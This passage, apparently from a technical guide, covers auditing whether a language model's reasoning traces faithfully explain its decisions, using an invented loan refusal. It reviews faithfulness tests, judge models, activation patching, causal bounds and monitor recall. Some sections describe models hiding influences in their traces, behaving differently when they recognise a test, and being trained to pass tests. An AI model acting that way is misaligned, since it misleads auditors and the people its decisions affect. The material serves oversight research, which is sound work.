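Flagging every trace in the collection would score 49. Most of the averages for the three tests that alter the trace are no higher than that, though the comparison is rough because the share of unfaithful traces varies by subject. The test that inserts mistakes did best on algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before. On the other subjects, the mistake was often in a step that didn't matter, so the answer stayed the same.

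The paraphrasing scores are weak evidence about the accuracy of the paraphrase test described earlier, because the benchmark uses a different version. Its rewordings "may invert or distort" the original meaning, and an unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. In the usual test, the rewording keeps the original meaning, and a changed answer is the warning sign.

The appendix reports accuracy, kappa and F1 but not sensitivity or specificity. A reader can derive both where the share of unfaithful traces, u, is known. With accuracy a and F1 written as a fraction F:

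> t = F × (1 − a) / (2 × (1 − F))
>
> sensitivity = t / u
>
> specificity = 1 − (1 − a − u + t) / (1 − u)

For Llama-3.1-8B on algebra, 22% of the traces were unfaithful. Inserting mistakes had an accuracy of 81.6% and an F1 of 66.7, which implies that it flagged about 84% of the unfaithful traces (sensitivity) and cleared about 81% of the faithful ones (specificity). The corresponding figures were 72% and 73% for truncation, and 54% and 72% for paraphrasing.

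These are rough estimates from at most 22 unfaithful traces. Inserting mistakes also did better here than with any other combination of model and subject. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B on algebra, they imply that the mistake test correctly flagged 28% of all traces, although only 26% were unfaithful. The researchers may have scored some tests on a subset of the traces.

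### Why judge models score better

The judge that assessed whole traces had the highest average score on every subject. It scored much lower, from 42 to 55, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most correct and faithful traces.

The judge's advantage may come partly from how Shen and colleagues produced the labels. The annotators and the judge assessed the same text, and the judge's prompt contained much the same definitions, warning signs and categories as the annotators' instructions. They should therefore often agree, even if both are wrong about the model.

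The invented refusal shows how an annotator and a judge could both be wrong. Its trace is coherent, skips no obvious step and reaches a conclusion its reasoning supports, so both would probably label it faithful. Yet removing the line about the religious association, which the trace never mentions, cut refusals from 80 in 100 to 60 in 100. They could also label a faithful trace unfaithful. A skipped step was the most common warning sign in the collection, but if the model really did skip that step in its reasoning, a trace that leaves it out is accurate.

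Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, reject human evaluation because, they argue, people can't tell whether a trace matches computations they can't follow. Shen and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether their warning signs match the model's actual decision process. Until someone answers it, a high score on the benchmark is good evidence that a judge can find poorly argued traces, but weaker evidence that it can find unfaithful ones.

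Detectors that use a model's internal activity have the same problem if they rely on the same labels. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that traces how information flows through Llama-3.1-8B as the model processes selected words. The detector represents this flow as one graph and the written sentences as another, then measures the distance between them. The researchers used the benchmark's human labels to train the detector to give unfaithful traces larger distances, then scored it against labels of the same kind.

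The detector's F1 ranged from 61 on logic to 80 on biology. The paper reports that the detector beat every method it was compared with, but the comparison omits the benchmark's best judge, which scored 78 on the same model's logic traces.

### Models edited to have a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid human labels by creating two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. They give one version the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. An explanation that calls her a researcher is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

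A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the rate at which it does so causal diagnosticity:

> diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

Random scores would give 0.5. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by putting the false facts in the prompt, and supplied the explanations instead of having the models write them. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

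| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent test, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases and significantly so in five. Even at its best, it ranked about two in five pairs wrongly. No test was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, the task of the four most like a decision with several considerations.

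A test's accuracy on one model was a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The filler test chose the faithful explanation in 82% of fact-checking pairs for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. Tests on larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed no clear trend in accuracy with size.

These scores come from versions of the tests that measure changes in probability. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, Qwen's scores for the four tests fell to between 0.004 and 0.278. These scores are far below what guessing would give because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and two explanations tie when neither one's alteration changes the answer. An auditor with access to token probabilities should therefore record them as well as the verdicts.

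The method depends on the edits working. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how probable the two explanations were under each model, since an edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful one. The edited models did so in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half the analogy pairs, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. Some of the low scores for analogies may therefore reflect failed edits rather than bad tests.

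In the invented case, the auditor could run a similar check on the lender's model. They would take applications that the model almost always approves and write two versions of the lender's instructions. One version would require a refusal if the applicant has been in their job for less than a year, and the other if their savings are below a set amount. Under either version, the model should refuse an applicant who fails both rules, for a reason the auditor already knows.

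If the truncation test gives the right explanation the higher score in 58 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is 48% to 67%, so the test may be no better than guessing on this model. Even a much better result would apply mainly to explicit rules, because a test that detects the effect of a written instruction could still miss a bias the model learned in training.

### Text tests compared with internal tests

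In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran a text test and an internal test on the same reasoning steps. They gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented names and asked it questions that took two to six lookups to answer. The model had to write down the result of each lookup.

In the text test, they replaced one result with a different name, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the internal test, they left the written name alone and used a technique called activation patching:

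1. Change one fact in the prompt so that the lookup gives a different name.
2. Run the model and store its activity in one layer where it writes that name.
3. Return to the original prompt and trace, and substitute the stored activity at the matching position.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it gives the answer that the different name leads to.

Both tests counted a step as used only if the answer changed to the predicted one. The text edit succeeded in 88.2% of cases and the patch in 76.9%, while patching a random position succeeded in 11.3%. In a case-by-case comparison, 111 steps passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patch test. The gap between the two tests' success rates was 20.2 percentage points for questions with two lookups and 6.6 points for those with six.

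Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text tests overstate how much a model relies on its written steps, and that auditors should treat the scores as upper bounds. A model may follow an edited step even if it reached its original answer another way.

However, some of the gap may come from failed patches. As a check, the researchers patched the original fact in the prompt, which the model needed to answer the question. The answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases, lower than the score for text editing, so the internal test misses some real dependence. In addition, 14 steps passed only the internal test, so a text result isn't a strict upper bound for any single step.

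Results from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B suggest that a model can write the steps it is asked for without relying on most of them. The researchers kept only runs with the right answer in the required format. In those runs, 68.4% of steps passed the internal test on questions with two lookups, but only 29.7% passed on questions with six. Across that range, scores on the text test were 9 to 19 points higher than on the internal test. The 83% ceiling comes from the larger model, so failed patches could also explain some of this fall.

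Both models are small, and the invented facts allowed only one route to each answer. In a loan decision, redundant reasons could hide the effect of a patch, just as they can hide the effect of deleting a sentence.

### When tests disagree

Two tests can give opposite results for the same explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests on explanations that four models wrote after answering, not on reasoning traces. One test edits the explanation to support another answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer. The other averages three scores, including one for a similar edit and one for whether the model detects that key words are missing from the question.

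Across six sets of questions, the tests disagreed on 50.4% of the explanations, with rates from 36% to 67% depending on the model and question set. The averaged test was nearly always more lenient on school maths problems and usually stricter on questions about causation.

Part of this disagreement comes from the cut-offs. The editing test gives a yes or no, but the averaged test gives a score. The researchers planned to count only the top quarter of scores as faithful. If 60% of explanations passed the editing test and exactly 25% passed the averaged test, the two would disagree on at least 35% of explanations even if they ranked them all identically. The published counts also don't match the planned cut-off. On the maths problems, nearly half the explanations passed the averaged test but failed the editing test, so far more than a quarter passed the averaged test overall. Tied scores at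 the cut-off could explain this.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests can disagree without any being wrong. They discuss explanations that select or score the facts in a model's input, but their argument seems to apply to traces too. Every such test requires choosing which alternatives to compare with the original case, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into a score.

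If an explanation names two facts as the reasons for a decision, an auditor can remove both and check whether the decision changes, which tests whether it depended on them. The auditor can also keep only those two facts and check whether the decision stays the same, which tests whether they were enough. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other because "these were the reasons" can mean either that the decision depended on the facts or that they were enough to produce it.

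The main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the principal reasons. In a hypothetical case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect equally gives 2 points each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the file had misstated the applicant's credit use, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

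Splitting the effect makes more sense if the notice is meant to apportion responsibility for the score than if it is meant to help applicants find errors or improve their chances. Shanklin and colleagues also favour comparing a refused applicant with someone who only just qualified rather than an especially strong applicant, which supports using a debt ratio of 35% to test the invented refusal.

The same reasoning applies to the invented case. Deleting the sentence about debt from the trace barely changed the refusal rate, but lowering the debt in the application cut the rate sharply. The two results are consistent because the first test measures the effect of the sentence and the second measures the effect of the debt itself.

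Tests can also disagree because of measurement error, which Shanklin and colleagues treat as a separate cause. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment shows that this error can be large. Each of their pairs was designed to have one correct ranking, and the tests often got it wrong. A lender might also run several tests and report only the one its model passes, so the auditor's advance plan should name the exact claim and the test that fits it.

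### Training a model to pass

Training a model to do better on one faithfulness test may not improve its results on others. Sun and colleagues studied this with three small models. They sampled several traces for each question and scored them with a single test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and measured the change on the other tests.

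Training on one of four text tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases for science questions and 51 of 72 for logic questions. If the tests were unrelated, about 36 would improve by chance, so some improvement seems to carry over, but not dependably. Training on the inserted-mistakes test, which rewards a changed answer, worsened results in 8 of 12 cases on the paraphrasing test, which rewards an unchanged answer.

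Results were steadier when the researchers trained on the unlearning test described earlier, which changes the model's weights. Scores on the other tests improved in 47 of 55 cases. Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning test as the better training target, but they don't claim that any of these tests measures true faithfulness.

As with Swaroop and colleagues' training, an improved score may mean only that the model has become easier to disturb. In one experiment, the researchers merged two trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Truncating the reasoning then lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 0.38, up from 0.12, while the paraphrase score moved slightly further from its ideal of zero.

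Traces can also improve without becoming more accurate accounts of the decision. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, although according to its trace the main benefits were aesthetic and might not improve health. After training, the trace linked the trip to a fact in the question about the benefits of rest. The new trace is a better argument for the same answer, but the comparison doesn't show why the model chose that answer.

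An auditor should therefore ask which tests the developer used in training and include at least one other. Changing the facts of the application also helps, because a more convincing trace alone can't hide the association's effect on the model's decisions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises a planted hint as a test in a share r of runs and always discloses the hint in those runs, but discloses similar influences at a rate d in ordinary work:

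> measured disclosure rate = r + (1 − r) × d

If r is 50% and d, the disclosure rate in real decisions, is 20%, the hint test gives a disclosure rate of 60%, three times the real rate. Mehta found that a notice about monitoring made no significant difference, but this is only partly reassuring, because a model could behave differently when a question seems unrealistic, even without a notice.

The risk that the model recognizes a test varies by test. An exact replay of the logged request is identical to the original request. An application with one plausible fact changed should also look ordinary. A note telling the model which decision to make is more conspicuous, and so is a trace with a sentence in an unfamiliar style.

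The auditor can search the test traces for remarks about being tested and compare disclosure rates between traces with and without such remarks. This won't catch a model that recognises the test but doesn't mention it in the trace. A stronger check uses influences already in the lender's files. In the invented case, the auditor could find past applications containing a branch manager's real recommendation, rerun them with and without it, and select those where it raised the approval rate. If the model acknowledged the real recommendations much less often than the planted ones, even when they had a similar effect on approvals, the 75% score from the hint test would be too high for ordinary decisions.

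## What the tests can show about one decision

Even a test that never made mistakes would measure rates over many runs, while the applicant wants to know about one refusal. In the invented case, three claims about the religious association are easy to confuse:

- About the model: it refuses loans more often when an application mentions a religious association.
- About this application: the model refuses it more often with the line about the association than without it.
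- About this refusal: the logged run would have ended in approval without the line.

A study of thousands of applications can support the claim about the model, but an average can hide opposite effects on different applicants. Scores that pool many cases, like the one Matton and colleagues use, have the same weakness. The claim about this application requires reruns of the same file. In the auditor's reruns, the model refused 80 times in 100 with the line and 60 times in 100 without it. With enough runs, the auditor could make that claim as certain as needed, but the claim about this refusal would still be open.

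### Why reruns cannot settle one run

Suppose that each run's random numbers determine what the model would decide with the line and also what it would decide without it. Every run then belongs to one of four groups. The two refusal rates limit the size of these groups but don't fix it, as these two possibilities for 100 runs show:

| What the run would produce | Line matters least | Line matters most |
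|---|---|---|
| Refusal with the line and without it | 60 | 40 |
| Refusal only with the line | 20 | 40 |
| Refusal only without the line | 0 | 20 |
| Approval with the line and without it | 20 | 0 |

Both columns give 80 refusals with the line and 60 without it. The line made the difference in 20 of the 80 refusals in the first column and in 40 in the second. More reruns would measure the two rates more precisely but couldn't show which column is right, because each run either has the line or doesn't. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) describes the same obstacle in medicine, where no experiment can show how one patient would do both with a treatment and without it.

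Pairing runs from the two versions doesn't help establish what drove one decision. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Be Monitored* that arbitrary pairs of responses don't show how the two outcomes are related, and that reusing a seed doesn't by itself recreate the original run's random state.

Statisticians studied this problem long before it arose for language models. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) considers a patient who sues a drug's manufacturer. It concludes that even the best and most extensive data, combined with strong assumptions, usually give only a range for the probability that the drug caused the patient's harm.

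### The probability of necessity

That probability has a standard definition. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without a given factor, given that both the factor and the outcome did occur. For the loan:

> PN = P(approval without the factor, given that the factor was present and the model refused)

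Let p₁ be the refusal rate with the factor and p₀ the rate without it. If nothing else differs between the two sets of runs, then:

> (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The lower bound is zero if p₀ is larger than p₁. Tian and Pearl prove that no one can tighten these bounds without further assumptions or data.

The formula follows from the four groups. Removing the line reduces the number of refusals by 20, so at least 20 runs must change from refusal to approval. At most 40 can change, because only 40 runs end in approval without the line. Dividing both numbers by the 80 refusals gives 25% and 50%. The same calculation for the debt-to-income ratio uses the 30 refusals that remained when the auditor lowered it from 43% to 35%.

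| Factor | Refusals with it | Refusals without it | Lower bound on PN | Upper bound on PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line about the association | 80% | 60% | 25% | 50% |
| Ratio of 43% instead of 35% | 80% | 30% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

If these rates are exact, the high debt ratio probably made the difference in the logged refusal, and the probability that the association did is between one in four and one in two. Both results depend on the alternatives the auditor chose. If the auditor had lowered the debt ratio only to 41%, the model would probably have refused more often than 30 times in 100, and the bounds for the debt ratio would have been lower.

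If RR = p₁/p₀, the lower bound equals 1 − 1/RR, which is above one half only when the factor more than doubles the refusal rate (RR > 2). The high ratio meets this condition because it multiplies the rate by 2.67, but the association multiplies it by only 1.33.

The upper bound is more informative here than it usually is in medicine. Most diseases are rare, so nearly everyone would be healthy without the exposure, and the data can't rule out that the exposure caused every case among those exposed. Refusals of this application are common even without the line, which means that many of the 80 refusals would have happened anyway.

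### Assuming the factor only works one way

The range shrinks to a single number if the factor can push the decision in only one direction. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". For the loan, it means that no run would end in approval with the line and refusal without it. The third group in the table of 100 runs is then empty, and PN equals its lower bound, which is 25% for the association and 62.5% for the debt.

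Monotonicity is a stronger assumption than it looks because it must hold in every individual run. Even a worse debt ratio could help an applicant in some runs, since any change to the application can alter an early word of the trace and, with it, the reasoning that follows. The changed wording might lead the model to dwell on the applicant's small savings in some runs and to mention a good repayment record in others. The association could also count for or against the applicant, since a treasurer might seem either trustworthy or overcommitted. If removing the line had raised the overall refusal rate, the auditor would know that monotonicity was false, but a fall in the rate doesn't show that it is true.

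Sanders, Faigman and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Etiology*, give an example in which assuming monotonicity would mislead. Half of a population has a gene variant that makes headaches clear up 24% of the time without aspirin and never with it. The other half has a second variant, and their headaches clear up 60% of the time with aspirin and never without it. Overall, 30% recover with aspirin and 12% without. Those rates alone show that the probability that aspirin cured someone who took it and recovered is at least 1 − 0.12/0.30, or 60%. Under monotonicity, it would be exactly 60%. But anyone who recovered after taking aspirin must have the second variant and wouldn't have recovered without it, so the true probability is 100%.

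Extra information can narrow the range. In one of Mueller and colleagues' examples, between 10% and 50% of people would survive only if vaccinated. The range is 55% to 75% among people of one ancestry and 0% to 25% among the rest.

The auditor can't divide up the runs as easily. The grouping has to be based on something the factor doesn't influence, as a patient's genes would be. The logged trace doesn't meet this requirement because the line about the association may have shaped it, so averaging only over runs with similar traces could hide the influence the auditor is looking for. The run's random numbers are the main part that the line couldn't have influenced.

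### Adding sampling error

The bounds above treat 80%, 60% and 30% as exact, but each comes from only 100 runs. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, use the delta method, a standard approximation, to work out how errors in the rates carry over to the bounds. For n runs of each version, it gives this standard error for the lower bound:

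> SE ≈ √(p₀(1 − p₀) / (n × p₁²) + p₀²(1 − p₁) / (n × p₁³))

The standard error of the association is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% range for the lower bound runs from 11% to 39%. The upper bound, 50%, has a range of 37% to 63%. Using the low end of the first range and the high end of the second, the auditor can place the probability of necessity between 11% and 63%.

For the debt, the same method gives a range of 51% to 100%. The upper bound is rough because it is the smaller of two quantities that are nearly equal here, and Cheng and colleagues show that the usual approximation can fail in such cases. Another common approximation puts the lower bound at 49%, so the auditor should give little weight to its being just above one half.

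More runs would remove only part of this uncertainty. If each version were run 1,000 times and the rates stayed the same, the range for the association would narrow to about 21% to 54%. With unlimited runs, it would still be 25% to 50%.

### When either reason was enough

A low probability of necessity doesn't mean the model ignored a factor. Suppose another applicant has both a high debt ratio and a short time in the job, and either is enough for the model to refuse. Correcting either alone lowers refusals only from 80 in 100 to 76, so the probability of necessity for each is between 5% and 30%. Correcting both lowers refusals to 10, so the probability that the two together made the difference is at least 87.5%. Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined.

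In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model follows a correct planted hint in 80% of runs and would reach the right answer without it in 25%, and the two are independent. With the hint, the model is right in 85% of runs. The hint makes the difference in only 60% of runs, because in another 20% the model follows it but would have been right anyway. Among its correct answers, the model used the hint in 94% but needed it in only 71%.

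In one of those other runs, a trace that cites the hint would be faithful even though the hint wasn't necessary for the answer. The same applies to the invented refusal. The bounds for debt imply that between 12.5% and 37.5% of the refusals would have happened at the lower ratio too, and in some of these the model may still have relied on the 43%.

Courts have a rule for a similar situation. Sanders and colleagues describe two negligently started fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so each person responsible can truthfully argue that the house would have burned anyway. Under American tort law, a defendant's conduct usually counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, makes an exception here and treats both fires as causes.

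To look for this pattern, the auditor can also ask whether a factor is enough to produce a refusal. Tian and Pearl define the probability of sufficiency as the probability that adding the factor would produce the outcome in a case where both the factor and the outcome were absent. Its lower bound is (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀). For the association this is 0.2/0.4, or 50%, so adding the line would turn at least half of the approvals given without it into refusals. This result is more serious than the 25% to 50% range for necessity suggests, but it still doesn't show what happened in the logged run.

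The probabilities for different factors also don't have to add up to 100%, because a refusal that needed both the high ratio and the association counts towards both. The upper bounds for the debt and the association add up to 137.5%.

### Replaying the run with its original random numbers

All of this uncertainty comes from not knowing what the same run would have done with one fact changed. Chatzi and colleagues address this more directly by reusing the original run's random numbers with the Gumbel-max method. The software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each possible next token and adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly its assigned probability. To replay the run, the software keeps the random numbers and recalculates the probabilities for the changed text.

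Suppose the model is about to describe the applicant's debts and only two tokens are possible. With the line about the association, "worrying" has a probability of 0.60 and "manageable" 0.40. Without the line, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. If the random numbers were 0.30 for "worrying" and 0.50 for "manageable", the totals would be:

| Token | Total with the line | Total without the line |
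|---|---|---|
| "Worrying" | ln 0.60 + 0.30 = −0.21 | ln 0.45 + 0.30 = −0.50 |
| "Manageable" | ln 0.40 + 0.50 = −0.42 | ln 0.55 + 0.50 = −0.10 |

The model wrote "worrying", but it would have written "manageable" if the line had been removed and the random numbers kept the same. If the first random number had been 1.00 instead of 0.30, it would have written "worrying" with or without the line. If removing the line had made "worrying" more likely, the replay could not have switched to "manageable". The method keeps the original token unless some other token has become relatively more likely, a property Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability.

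In this example, the Gumbel-max method changes "worrying" to "manageable" in 25% of the runs that originally produced "worrying". Another way of drawing tokens would give a much higher figure. Software could list the tokens from most to least probable, draw one number between 0 and 1, and go down the list, adding up the probabilities until the total exceeds that number. With the line, any number below 0.60 gives "worrying". Without the line, "manageable" moves to the top of the list, and any number below 0.55 gives "manageable". The token then changes in 0.55/0.60, or 92%, of the runs that originally produced "worrying".

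Both methods produce each token at the same rate, so no number of ordinary reruns could tell them apart. Their answers, 25% and 92%, are the lower and upper bounds from Tian and Pearl's formula. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out that two causal models can give the same result for every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular run. They defend the Gumbel method because it is simple and has long been used in research on human choice. Those are reasons to adopt it as a convention, but they don't make it true of the lender's software.

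In the invented case, the lender stored the state of its random number generator at every token, so the auditor can replay the run using the same method as the lender's software. That removes the doubt about how the software picked each token, provided the server also repeats its calculations exactly. If the lender hadn't stored those states, the auditor could use Ravfogel and colleagues' procedure, which generates random numbers that would have produced the logged text. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so the result is a rate rather than a single answer. The procedure also requires the probability of every possible token at each step.

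### When the replayed text diverges

Even with a perfect log, the result also depends on an assumption about how to match random numbers to tokens. Suppose that without the line, the trace begins "The applicant's ratio" instead of "The ratio". Every later word shifts position. Chatzi and colleagues match random numbers to tokens by position, so the random numbers that helped choose "exceeds" now help choose an unrelated word. Matching them sentence by sentence would be equally reasonable and could give a different decision. After the texts diverge, nothing about the model determines which matching is correct.

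Experiments show how quickly this happens. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a captain called Lyra, who finds treasure and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve and replayed the rest with the same random numbers. The next sentence and a half stayed nearly the same, but Maeve was reunited with her lost love. Ravfogel and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. When they replayed sentences about the museum, other details changed too. In one, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder changed to a pope.

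Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that the same token can mean different things in different contexts. In their example, a game-playing agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. When the animal is a lion, option 2 is to confront it. Replaying the random numbers from the bear case makes the agent more likely to confront the lion, although its first choice suggests caution. They propose replaying the meaning of the choice, here cautious or courageous, instead of the token.

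In their tests, the method kept the meaning more consistent than replaying tokens did. But it is designed to preserve meaning, so this result doesn't show that it finds what the model would have done. The answer also depends on which categories of meaning the analyst chooses. An auditor who classified traces as strict or lenient might get a different answer from one who classified them by the reasons they contain.

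A control can help the auditor judge how much a replay shows. Suppose the auditor removes the line, replays the logged run and gets an approval instead of a refusal. The auditor then replays the run 20 more times, keeping the line but making a different harmless rewording elsewhere in the file each time, and gets 4 approvals. Removing the line changed the outcome, but so did some rewordings that had nothing to do with religion. The logged refusal was evidently so finely balanced that many trivial changes would have reversed it.

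Four in 20 is also about what the auditor should expect if the random numbers carry over no useful information once the texts diverge. Each replay would then be like a fresh run, and fresh runs of the unchanged application end in approval 20% of the time. On the same assumption, removing the line would reverse 40% of refusals and lowering the debt ratio would reverse 70%. Both figures fall within the bounds calculated from the refusal rates.

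Replay is more useful for comparing many runs. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, invent census records, then replayed them with each person's sex changed. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing medians would have shown no difference. But most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men.

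### Bounds on what a monitor detects

The same gap between rates and single runs affects hint tests. In the earlier example, the branch manager's note raised approvals from 20 in 100 to 60 in 100, and the traces for 30 of those 60 approvals disclosed the note. The score of 75%, which is 30 disclosures divided by 40 additional approvals, is only an upper bound.

In October 2026 Fu and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. They define causal recall as the share of intervention-caused outcomes that a monitor detects, where an intervention-caused outcome is one that would not have happened without the planted cue. If d is the disclosure rate and R is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, the lower bound on the probability of necessity, then:

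> (d + R − 1) / R ≤ causal recall ≤ d / R

The left side can't go below 0 and the right side can't go above 1. For the manager's note, d is 0.5 and R is two thirds, so causal recall lies between 25% and 75%. Recall is 25% if the note caused only 40 of the 60 approvals and 20 of the 30 disclosures were in the other 20 approvals, because then only 10 of the 40 approvals it caused disclosed the note.

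According to Fu and colleagues, an OpenAI research note published on 20 October independently derived equivalent bounds. The bounds meet when the target outcome never occurs without the cue, because the cue then caused every occurrence of that outcome. This is another reason to plant hints that point to answers the model would otherwise never give. When a cue has little effect, R is close to zero and random variation can dominate the estimate. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) provides a method for filtering out cases dominated by noise.

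The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained models to show a cue's influence more clearly in their traces. With one training method, Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic questions rose by 12.5 points under the upper bound but fell by 6.2 points under the lower bound. The lower-bound scores improved in 26 of 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, so the training probably helped in most cases. But the researchers caution that higher scores don't establish that causal recall rose.

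### How courts reason from groups to individuals

Courts have long had to decide individual cases using evidence about groups. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, distinguish two kinds of expert evidence. Framework evidence addresses a general question, such as whether benzene can cause leukaemia. Diagnostic evidence applies the general finding to one person, for example to determine whether benzene caused a particular plaintiff's leukaemia. They argue that courts should apply different standards to the two, because an expert may be qualified to give one but not the other.

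If a model discloses half of the hints planted in its prompts, that is evidence about its traces in general. An auditor would need a further argument to conclude that the trace of one particular refusal left something out.

In American lawsuits over toxic substances, plaintiffs must show that the exposure more probably than not caused their illness. Many courts have accepted evidence that the exposure more than doubles the risk, and a few have required it. Tian and Pearl's lower bound supports accepting such evidence, because more than doubling the risk puts the probability of necessity above one half if the studies are sound and other factors don't distort the comparison.

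The bound doesn't justify rejecting a claim just because the risk less than doubled. Sanders and colleagues discuss lawsuits over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, in which one plaintiff's expert estimated that the drug raised the risk of diabetes by a factor of 1.6. That puts the probability that the drug caused her diabetes at 37.5% or more, and the true probability could be much higher. The court excluded the expert's opinion that the drug had caused her diabetes, and noted that her weight and other risk factors had stronger links to the disease.

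A doubling rule also depends on how common the outcome is without the factor. Sanders and colleagues give hypothetical figures in which oestrogen causes 150 extra cases of a cancer per 100,000 women each year, whether or not they are obese. This raises the rate from 50 to 200 among women who aren't obese, a factor of four, but from 150 to 300 among obese women, a factor of two. Only the women who aren't obese clearly pass the threshold, even though the drug's added risk is the same for both groups.

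The rule works even less well for the invented refusal. The model refuses the application 60% of the time without the line about the association, so no factor can double that rate. When a refusal is already more likely than not, an auditor who applied the rule would clear every factor, including religion. Sanders and colleagues stress that the level of proof a court requires is partly a policy choice. A lender or regulator could reasonably decide that a 25% chance that religion decided a loan is too high.

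Sanders and colleagues raise other objections that matter less for models. Studies may be badly designed, and the people in them may differ from the plaintiff in age, dose or genes. The auditor avoids most of these problems by giving the same model the same file many times and changing only one fact. Doctors can occasionally run a similar test on a patient, such as exposing them to suspected allergens one at a time, but this works only for effects that appear quickly and then go away. In an example loosely based on the Lipitor cases, a woman's cholesterol fell whenever she took the drug and rose when she stopped, so her doctors could tell that the drug lowered it. They couldn't use the same method to find out whether the drug had caused her diabetes.

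An auditor can therefore establish a claim about one application with more confidence than courts usually have about one patient. The remaining uncertainty comes from the random draws in the original run. A lender could remove these by having the model always choose the most probable token and using software that repeats its calculations exactly. Each version of the file would then get the same decision on every run, so a single run without the line would show whether it had made the difference. The auditor would still need to test harmless rewordings, because even moving a comma can change the decision.

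## Combining the results and writing the finding

An auditor who starts with the cheapest relevant tests can often skip the expensive ones, because an early result may answer the question or show that a later test would reveal nothing. For the invented refusal, a sensible order is:

| Order | Test | Runs | When to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rerun the unchanged application | 100 | If refusals are rare, check the records, because the setup may not match the original |
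| 2 | Change the cited reasons and the suspected omission, one at a time | 100 per factor | If an unmentioned factor matters, find out which part of it is responsible before testing the trace |
| 3 | Reword the same passages without changing the facts | 100 per passage | If rewording has as much effect as the change did, don't attribute the effect to the fact |
| 4 | Redraw the answer after the logged trace and after an empty one | 200 | If the refusal rates match, skip the edits to single sentences |
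| 5 | Edit or regenerate single sentences, with controls | 200 or more per sentence | If harmless edits have as much effect, report no result for that sentence |
| 6 | Plant a hint that resembles the suspected influence | 200 or more | If the model rarely follows the hint, don't calculate a disclosure rate |

Most closed models can't continue from a supplied trace, so for those the auditor would go straight from the rewordings to the hint test.

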